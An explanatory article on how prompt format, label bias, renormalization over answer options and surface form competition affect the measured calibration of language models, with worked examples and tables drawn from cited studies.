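# How prompt format, label bias and answer wording affect language model calibration

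## How answer probabilities are read from a language model, and two meanings of "calibration"

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots use these probabilities to write replies, but researchers and engineers also use them directly. For instance, a hospital that sorts patients' messages with a language model could act on an answer with a probability of 95% and pass an answer with 55% to a nurse. This works only if the model is calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right.

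The probability a language model gives an answer depends on the question. It also depends on the order and letters of the options, the words used as labels, the examples in the prompt and the number of ways to word the answer, none of which should matter. The way researchers obtain the probability helps explain how these factors affect it.

### Next-token probabilities

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by a company that hosts openly available models, gives a plain account of the process. The model cuts its input text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It then computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

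$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for a model like GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020). The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Positive" is one unit higher than that of "Negative", "Positive" is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

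To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. To get an answer and its probability, researchers usually stop before the first pick and look at the distribution.

### From the next token to an answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used GPT-3 to decide whether film reviews were favourable, with prompts like this one:

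```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

To classify the review "Amazing." as positive or negative, a researcher compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. The more probable label is the model's answer. Other tokens also get some probability, so researchers commonly divide both labels' probabilities by their total. The resulting probability of the chosen label is the model's confidence. The next section discusses the effects of this division.

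The template of that prompt is its fixed text and layout ("Input:", "Sentiment:", the line breaks), into which any review can go. Slides from Stanford University use a different template for the same task, an unfinished sentence that begins "The sentiment of the sentence" and stops just before the answer. The two labeled reviews are demonstrations, worked examples that show the model the task without changing its parameters. The verbalizer maps each class to the word that stands for it. "Good" and "bad" could have replaced "Positive" and "Negative", but would have given different probabilities.

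For models trained to follow instructions, a chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking. These tokens differ from model to model, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. A space before the answer can also matter, because many vocabularies contain "Positive" with and without a leading space as two separate tokens, each with its own probability. LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for a widely used testing tool, explains that the tool normally puts a space between prompt and answer but drops it when applying a chat template.

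Multiple-choice questions work similarly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question asking who was the first president of the United States. The prompt lists Barack Obama as (A), George Washington as (B) and Michael Jackson as (C), then ends with "Answer:". The researcher compares the probabilities of the three labels and takes the probability of (B) as the model's confidence in Washington. The comparison is simple because each option corresponds to a single token. Listing the options also defines which answers are possible. Without the list, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities, because the probability of the correct answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

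Cloze prompting, as Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call it in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, is an older method. The prompt contains the question but not the options. The researcher appends each candidate answer in turn and computes the probability of its text. If an answer has several tokens, the researcher multiplies their probabilities. For "George Washington", this is the probability of "George" after the question times the probability of "Washington" after the question and "George". Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, do the same for classes with long names, such as a bank's "card_in_transit". At each step they divide the probability only among tokens that could continue a permitted label, so the labels' probabilities add up to one.

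Robinson and colleagues object that cloze prompting mixes how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as English, so a correct answer in odd or archaic wording scores badly. With lettered options, the wording no longer affects the score, but the model has to connect letters to contents, and models differ a great deal in this. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, OpenAI's code model Codex got 43.0% right with unadjusted cloze scores and 83.0% with letters. GPT-3 got 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with cloze scores corrected for how common each answer's text was.

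A researcher can also let the model write its answer and check whether the right letter appears. Hugging Face compared this with two ways of using probabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The test's original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so a model can score the point even if its most probable next token is an unrelated word. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, requires the model to output the letter itself. An early-2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness computed the probability of each letter together with the full text of its answer. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored close to chance with the original code and HELM (26.2% and 25.6%) but 33.3% with the Harness. These figures are accuracies, but confidence is computed from the same probabilities,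 so it also depends on the method used to read them.

Not every company gives access to token probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM stopped using them because services such as Anthropic's for Claude 3 did not provide them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that ChatGPT returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens and Google's Gemini returned none, though Dhar and colleagues have since obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2025 paper also notes that the first token of a reply may begin a preliminary remark, in which case its probability is not the probability of any answer.

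### Statistical calibration and how to measure it

Suppose a researcher has a confidence for every answer on a test. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words, of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, one expects eighty to be right. The definition concerns groups of predictions, since a single answer is simply right or wrong.

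No finite test can check the definition at every value of $p$, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to put predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

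There are $M$ bins and $n$ predictions, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose the sentiment prompt has classified 200 reviews and the confidences fall into three bins.

| Reviews in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

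The ECE is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.09. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and the absolute value keeps these errors from cancelling. Errors within the same bin do cancel, so if all 200 reviews go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.815, the accuracy is 0.745 and the ECE drops to 0.07, although no prediction has changed.

An ECE value depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each, and count only the most probable option for each question. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE as sensitive to the number of bins and to how the predictions are spread across them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*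 (2026) adds that when accuracy is high, a model with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that assigns 98% confidence to every answer and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 0.01, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Zeroing the instrument

Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting label bias, a tendency to favour some labels whatever the input. They replaced "Amazing" in the sentiment prompt with the string "N/A", which is neither favourable nor unfavourable. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias from inputs like "N/A" and divides it out. In a footnote, they compare GPT-3 to a voltmeter or weighing scale that needs zeroing before use, and state that "this goal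 is distinct from statistical calibration", which concerns confidence and accuracy.

Correcting for a model's bias toward one label can make its classifications much more accurate. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a high probability even for unfavourable reviews, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 68% classified 94% of the validation reviews correctly using the same probabilities. But the cut-off only determines which label is chosen, not whether 90% of the reviews given a 90% probability of "Positive" are in fact favourable.

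Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference between the two meanings of "calibration". Both classify film reviews, half of which are favourable. Both give each label a probability of 50% when "N/A" replaces the review, so contextual calibration has no label bias to remove from either model.

The constant model also gives each label a probability of 50% on every real review. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the correct label.

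The overconfident model puts 99% on one label or the other for every real review and is right 70% of the time, equally often for each label, so its ECE is 0.29. Given "N/A" as the review, it splits its probability evenly between the labels, so dividing by those probabilities changes nothing. The error is that its logit gaps are too large. A confidence of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the two logits, while 70% corresponds to about 0.85, so dividing every gap by 5.4 corrects the confidence. Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities can only add a constant to the gaps, and a constant that lowered the confidence of "Positive" answers would raise that of "Negative" ones.

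The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.294, worse than the constant model's 0.25, even though it is right 70% of the time. If its confidence were cut to 70%, it would score 0.21.

A model can also have label bias and still be calibrated. Suppose 62% of a test's correct answers are "Yes", and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 62% on every question and on the content-free input "N/A". The model has label bias in Zhao's sense, but its ECE is zero because the bias happens to match the share of "Yes" answers in the test. Changing its probabilities to an even split would make it less calibrated on this test.

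Researchers have had to work around this ambiguity since the 2021 paper. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, distinguish their work on uncertainty from papers, including Zhao's, that use "calibration" to mean improving accuracy. Dhar and colleagues raise the same issue about methods that subtract an estimated label prior, which is the distribution over labels that a model and prompt produce before the input's content is taken into account. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the word for a more demanding goal, that the model's probabilities should match the true probability of each label given the input. The constant model has perfect ECE but would fail that test on almost any review.

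Although the two goals are separate, label bias can affect the ECE. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied small models before and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, 4-bit quantization raised the ECE of SmolLM2-135M by 0.154, the largest increase in the study. The model could barely tell questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No", before or after quantization, but its share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, on a test where 62% of the correct answers are "Yes". Abbas and colleagues then added a constant to the gap between the two answers' scores, fitted on one half of the questions and applied to the other. With this correction, quantization lowered the ECE by 0.031 instead of raising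 it.

This also happened with a model that was not guessing. Llama-3.2-1B separates BoolQ's yes and no questions fairly well, and its smaller ECE rise of 0.037 became a fall of 0.008 after the same adjustment. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the changes in ECE were small, and most of them remained after the adjustment.

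## Raw answer probabilities and probabilities renormalized over the options

Suppose a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and a model gives "A" a probability of 0.12 as the next token, "B" 0.04, "C" 0.02 and "D" 0.02. The four letters total 0.20, and the other 0.80 goes to tokens such as "The", a line break or the first word of an explanation. The model's answer is A, and its confidence can be stated as the raw probability, 0.12, or as the probability renormalized over the four options, 0.12/0.20 = 0.60.

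One is the raw answer probability, 0.12, which is the probability of the token among all possible continuations. The other is the renormalized answer probability, which is the raw probability divided by the total for all permitted answers. That total is the answer mass. With $x$ for the prompt and $\mathcal{L}$ for the set of permitted answers:

$$p_{\text{raw}}(\ell) = P(\ell \mid x), \qquad m = \sum_{\ell' \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell' \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{norm}}(\ell) = \frac{p_{\text{raw}}(\ell)}{m}$$

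In the example the answer mass $m$ is 0.20, so the renormalized probability of A is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

The raw probability is the chance that the model will emit this token next. If a program sampled many replies to the prompt, about 12 in 100 would start with "A". The renormalized probability is the chance of each permitted answer, given that the model picks one of them. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), an early study of calibration in question answering, described it as confidence "with respect to the candidate list". The two numbers agree only when the answer mass is 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that this is always true of "typed deciders", systems that return a distribution directly over the options. A language model can always assign probability to other text.

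Dividing every option's probability by the same number does not change which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but calibration error can change a lot. Suppose a test consists of questions like the one above and the model is right on 60% of them. The raw probabilities have an ECE of 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, while the renormalized ones have an ECE of zero.

Raw probabilities can also make an overconfident model appear well calibrated. Suppose a model's renormalized confidence is 0.90, its accuracy is 60%, and its answer mass is two thirds. Its raw confidence is then 0.60 and its raw ECE is zero, because the probability it assigns to other words offsets its overconfidence. A new prompt that raised the answer mass to 1 would raise the raw ECE to 0.30, although the relative probabilities of the options had not changed.

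### How much the choice matters in practice

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured the difference in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of 15 open models with one to eight billion parameters. The calibration comparison covers five of these, all tuned to follow instructions: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model took five tests, with five prompt variants per test: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (the topic of a news story), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options).

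Each of the 125 cells is one model on one test with one prompt variant. Karmakar and Chatterjee drew 500 questions from each test and used the same 500 in every cell for that test, so a difference between two of those cells cannot come from the choice of questions. They read confidence from the first generated token and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins, once with raw and once with renormalized probabilities.

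The two definitions gave ECE values that differed by 0.149 on average. The median difference was 0.065, so a minority of cells with large differences raises the average. The difference was over 0.05 in 54.4% of cells and over 0.20 in 24.0%.

| Prompt variant | Mean difference in ECE | Median | Cells over 0.05 | Cells over 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the answer | 0.135 | 0.028 | 40% | 24% |
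| Instruction moved before the question | 0.085 | 0.056 | 56% | 4% |
| Three demonstrations | 0.247 | 0.204 | 72% | 52% |
| Changed output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 56% | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 48% | 16% |

The most extreme result was for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the changed output format, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalized ones. Renormalizing can only raise confidence, and here it removed nearly all the error, so the raw probabilities must have been close to zero on reviews that the model mostly classified correctly. The model therefore looks very poorly calibrated or well calibrated depending on which probabilities are used.

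Karmakar and Chatterjee attribute the large differences for demonstrations and changed formats to probability spreading over reasoning words and over the letters in the examples. The part about letters is doubtful, because letters that are permitted answers stay in the denominator. Only probability on tokens outside the permitted set can make the two definitions give different values. The software returned only the 200 most probable tokens, which could have distorted the answer mass, but these tokens covered over 96% of the letters' probability in every test.

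The 0.149 is an absolute difference, so it does not indicate which definition gives the lower error. Renormalizing does not guarantee a low error. On MMLU-Pro, the renormalized ECE ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B.

### Chain-of-thought answers marked by their first character

The same audit contains a scoring failure with a related cause. On the two reasoning tests, the changed-format prompt told the model to think step by step (writing out a "chain of thought") and put the letter of its answer on the last line. The scoring program took the first character of the reply as the answer, but replies tended to open with words like "The", "Looking" or "Let", whose first letters are not options. The program's fallback was to look for a letter alone on a line, but the letter was usually inside a sentence.

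On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 79.6% accuracy with the other four prompts and 14.2% with this one, where all five scored below the 25% that guessing would give.

Karmakar and Chatterjee corrected the scores in two ways without asking the models to reason again. First, they searched the stored replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B" and, if they found none, for a single letter near the end. This raised average accuracy to 75.5% and recovered 93.8% of the loss. Second, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each model's reasoning and had the model generate one more letter, with only A to D allowed. This raised average accuracy to 80.8% and recovered 102.7% of the loss. The figure exceeds 100% because the models did slightly better after reasoning than on the other prompts.

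The repairs disagreed mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B (71.0% against 89.6%). That model sometimes repeated "B. B. B." or reached its 256-token limit, and the text search then picked a letter that was not its final answer.

Confidence read from the first token has the same weakness. When the model is about to reason before answering, the raw probabilities of the options tend to be small, but renormalizing them can produce a confidence that looks the same as one from a model that answers immediately.

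### Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the format

Both problems arise because a model is uncertain about two things at once: which option is right, and whether to begin its reply with an option at all. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, call these answer uncertainty and format uncertainty. Writing $y$ for a reply and $F$ for its format, they split the raw probability into two factors:

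$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{P(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \; \underbrace{P(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

When the format is "begin with an option letter", the first factor is the renormalized probability and the second is the answer mass. In the opening example, 0.12 = 0.60 × 0.20. The split assumes that every reply belongs to exactly one format.

He et al. tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, using the raw probability as the confidence. Without demonstrations, the pretrained models (trained only to continue text) were underconfident, and the total probability they gave to the answer letters was low. Five demonstrations raised this total, and the ECE fell sharply. He et al. conclude that the demonstrations mainly taught the models how to reply and hardly changed their uncertainty about the answer.

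Results with a second prompt format support this interpretation. This format labels the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and ends the prompt with an open parenthesis, so the model has already started to give an option when the researcher measures the letter's probability. With this format, the gap in ECE between prompts with and without demonstrations was much smaller.

By contrast, the models He and colleagues call aligned (those trained further on human-written answers and human preferences) readily began their answers with a letter, but they were overconfident with and without demonstrations. To find out why, He and colleagues trained Llama-1 7B on the trivial task of picking the option that matched a given English word. Some versions of the training rewarded only the format, for example "(A)" over "It's (A)", and others rewarded the right choice.

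Training on the format left the model's calibration on MMLU close to that of the pretrained model with demonstrations. Training on the choice of answer made the model overconfident on MMLU, although the task taught it nothing about MMLU's subjects. He and colleagues argue that ordinary alignment changes the model's uncertainty about both the format and the answer, and that the change in answer uncertainty causes the overconfidence.

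Renormalizing cannot correct that overconfidence, because it removes only the format factor. He and colleagues instead divided the logits of Llama-2-Chat 70B by a constant, chosen for each task so that the model's probabilities came close to those of the pretrained model. The constant ranged from 1.25 on OpenBookQA to 3.62 on a test of toxic comments. This correction depends on their assumption that the pretrained model is calibrated once the format factor is removed. The assumption held best for their largest model, Llama-2 70B, but Jiang and colleagues found that the older models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated even after renormalizing. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, a T5 model gave "respiration" a renormalized probability of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

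### What the answer mass measures

The best argument for raw probabilities is that probability outside the options might be a sign of doubt. A model that classifies all four options as wrong, or can't interpret the question, could put its probability on "None" or "I". Renormalizing would discard this information. It also gives the most probable of four options a probability of at least 0.25, however small their raw probabilities are.

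Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, expected raw probabilities to express this kind of general uncertainty. They tested up to 20 models on four multiple-choice tests, using four prompts with three demonstrations each. Answer mass depended strongly on how well the prompt matched the type of model.

| Prompt | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
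|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, ends "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, ends "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Detailed instructions, ends "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Detailed instructions, ends with an answer tag | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

A raw probability cannot exceed the answer mass. The average raw confidence of the instruction-tuned models is therefore at most 0.36 with the second prompt, even if every answer is right, but can reach 0.99 with the first. The questions are the same, so doubt about the answers can explain little of this difference. Müller and colleagues concluded that raw probabilities gave a misleading picture of calibration, while renormalized probabilities gave a meaningful one.

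*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of the options and the question separately on older models. When the models saw MMLU's options without the questions, their average answer mass, the total probability they gave to the options, was 67%, against 0% without the options. Accuracy was between 24% and 30% in both cases, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and answer mass by only 3. Models learn from the options which strings they may answer with, and the question helps them choose among those strings.

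For some models, higher answer mass went with lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the rank correlation between answer mass and accuracy across prompts with different numbers of demonstrations was −0.91 for OPT 30B, a pretrained model, and 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models that classify images as safe or unsafe. The study ran 15 prompts on each of 14 model-test pairs. The images whose answer mass varied most between prompts had more classification errors than the most stable images in only 7 of the 14 pairs, which is what chance would give. The images whose renormalized score varied most had more errors in all 14. Raw and renormalized scores also varied on nearly the same images (median rank correlation 0.971), so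 renormalizing doesn't make a score independent of the prompt.

### When renormalizing hides a failure

Renormalizing over the options gives probabilities that sum to one even if the model was about to answer with something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. The prompt showed a model a multiple-choice question and a short note, and asked how many of a hundred readers who had only the note would answer correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D", and the model began by following that instruction.

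In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability that rounds to 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Renormalizing over those five numbers still produced a forecast. Guo and colleagues checked whether the forecasts were higher for questions that the reader then got right, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). The AUC averaged 0.493 over three Qwen3 models. It rose to 0.615 when they started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" and kept the options and renormalization the same.

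The renormalized score can still be useful when the answer options have little total probability. Guo and colleagues also tested a method that shows a model its own answer and takes the probability of "True" as the confidence that the answer is right. The default version in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating uncertainty, uses the raw probability. On 500 MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the raw score was no better than guessing. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it was worse than guessing. Renormalizing "True" against "False" at the same position gave AUCs of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA.

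The answer mass, one of the two factors of the raw probability, may explain this. When it is this small, it can vary by orders of magnitude between questions for reasons unrelated to the answer, and this variation outweighs the preference for "True" over "False". Renormalizing removes the variation. AUC measures only ranking, so a score with an AUC of 0.860 may still have a high ECE.

Müller and colleagues tested the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on 25,316 questions with four prompts, and no option letter was ever among its 20 most probable tokens. When they restricted its output to A, B, C and D, it gave no invalid answers. They warn that this restriction produces answers in the right form without any understanding of the task, which is why they first compared prompts by answer mass.

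A better remedy is to read the probabilities at the position where the model gives its answer. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, studied models that judge which of two statements, A or B, fits a video. They had each model write a short answer, found where the letter appeared and read the probabilities at that position. A and B together had at least 87% of the probability for all four models in their main comparison.

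The answer mass needed depends on the purpose. Guo and colleagues treat a median answer mass below 0.5 as a warning sign. Wiegreffe and colleagues test single questions by checking whether the missing probability, which may belong to other wordings of an option, could change the answer. If the top option has 0.55 and the second 0.35, only 0.10 lies elsewhere. Adding all of it to the second option would bring that option to 0.45, so the answer could not change. In the example with 0.12 and 0.04, the options are 0.08 apart and 0.80 lies elsewhere, so the answer could change, and the renormalized confidence of 0.60 in A depends on assuming that the missing probability is neutral between the options.

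Renormalizing is common in recent calibration studies, including *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend it for comparisons between papers and between tests with different numbers of options, but ask researchers to state which definition they used and, where possible, to show how much the ECE changes under the other. Researchers can also report the answer mass without running the model again. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) renormalizes the probabilities of the four possible responses to each questionnaire item and reports their original total as a measure of how closely the model followed the format.

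## Surface form competition: when one answer can be worded in several ways

Some of the probability that a model places outside the permitted answers may be on other wordings of a permitted answer. Suppose a question has the options "computer" and "typewriter". Given a cloze prompt, which leaves the options out, the model assigns 0.30 to "typewriter", 0.25 to "computer" and 0.20 to "PC". "Typewriter" scores highest, although "computer" and "PC" have the same meaning here and together receive 0.45. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so each wording of an answer takes probability from the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, using "surface form" to mean a string that expresses some meaning, and introduced it with the pair "computer" and "PC".

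The effect is worst when the listed wording is rare. One question in CommonsenseQA asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model is much more likely to produce "Bathtub", which is not on the list. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but after Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher.

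Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. For each option $\ell$, let $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ be the set of all strings that express it, including $\ell$ itself. The probability of the option in any wording, and the total amount of competition, are

$$P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{G}_\ell} P(z \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

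In the example, the grouped probability of "computer" is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. If "typewriter" has no other wording, the competition is 0.20. Choosing the option with the highest grouped probability would solve the problem, but nobody can list every wording of every option.

### Dividing by the probability of the wording

Holtzman and colleagues avoid the list by asking how much the question raises an option's probability. Their starting point is pointwise mutual information, which Bayes' rule lets one write in two ways:

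$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The left side divides the probability of the option $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability without any question. A rare wording has a small denominator, so its rarity no longer lowers its score. On the right side, $P(x)$ is the same for every option, so the score ranks the options by how probable each makes the question. This ranking uses the probability of only one string, the question, so different wordings of an answer don't compete for probability.

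In practice $P(y)$ is hard to estimate, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to score fragments without context. Holtzman and colleagues therefore use a short neutral phrase from the task, such as "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. The result is domain conditional pointwise mutual information (domain PMI below):

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The division has the same form as a prior correction, with the neutral phrase in the role of "N/A".

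Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, domain PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 without demonstrations, in percent:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | Domain PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
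| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Domain PMI fails in the last two rows. Holtzman and colleagues think that the right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases, so an answer's high probability without the question is useful evidence that it is right. In HellaSwag, the wrong continuations are odd even without the context, and domain PMI removes that clue.

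To test whether competition explains the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. They scored "the bar closed" after each of the two causes, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", instead of scoring each cause after "The bar closed because". In the original form, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it some 55 times less probable. In the reversed form, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either wording.

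Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason for the low accuracy of raw probabilities, but the accuracies on the reversed questions support this only weakly. Raw scoring improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three. For the largest GPT-3 it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, although the reversed questions have no competition between wordings. Something besides competition must therefore contribute to Domain PMI's 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing is more natural.

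### Why the score is not a probability of being right

Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the bath question and 0.0004 after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00001 respectively. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 10 and 200. These scores can't be probabilities because they exceed 1. Converting them into probabilities would require summing such ratios over every possible string. Wiegreffe and colleagues think that sum would take too much computation and would be unreliable, because models estimate very rare strings badly.

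Dividing each score by the total for the listed options gives "Whirlpool bath" a share of 200/210 = 0.95. This share depends heavily on the answer's probability after the neutral phrase. If another neutral phrase gave "Whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, its score would be 20 and its share 0.67. The method would choose the same answer with much lower confidence, and it has no step that compares either share with how often such answers are right.

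Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the division creates a new competition. If a model gives an answer a high probability for many questions, that answer also has a high probability before any particular question, so the division lowers its score. A calibrated confidence should sometimes take that earlier probability into account, as in the yes/no test where most of the correct answers were "Yes".

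### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the effect without knowing any of the synonyms. Let $a$ be the raw probability of the top option, $b$ that of the second, and $r$ the probability outside the options, which is one minus the answer mass. The total competition cannot exceed $r$, since all the missing wordings are outside the list. The top option is also the one with the highest grouped probability whenever

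$$r < a - b$$

Adding the probabilities of other wordings never lowers an option's total, so the top option's group has probability at least $a$. Every other option has probability at most $b$ and can gain at most $r$, so its group has at most $b + r$. If $r < a - b$, then $b + r < a$, so the top option's group still has the highest probability. The proof assumes that no listed option is a wording of another.

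Suppose a model gives a question's five options probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, which leaves 0.05 for all other answers. Even if all of that 0.05 belongs to other wordings of the second option, its total is only 0.25, and the first option still wins. If a question instead has two options at 0.30 and 0.20, 0.50 is left over. The second option's total could then be as high as 0.70, so the model's choice may depend on how the options are worded. Surface form competition can't change the top answer when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, but it can also be absent when the leftover is larger, for example if the whole 0.50 is on "I don't know".

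The most direct way to meet the condition is to list the options in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared cloze prompts, which contain only the question, with prompts that list lettered options. With one demonstration, the results on MMLU were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Answer mass, question only | Accuracy, question only | Answer mass, letters | Accuracy, letters | Questions where the bound holds, letters |
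|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (pretrained) | 2.5 | 33.9 | 97.9 | 27.3 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci (pretrained) | 4.4 | 38.5 | 98.7 | 41.2 | 88.2 |
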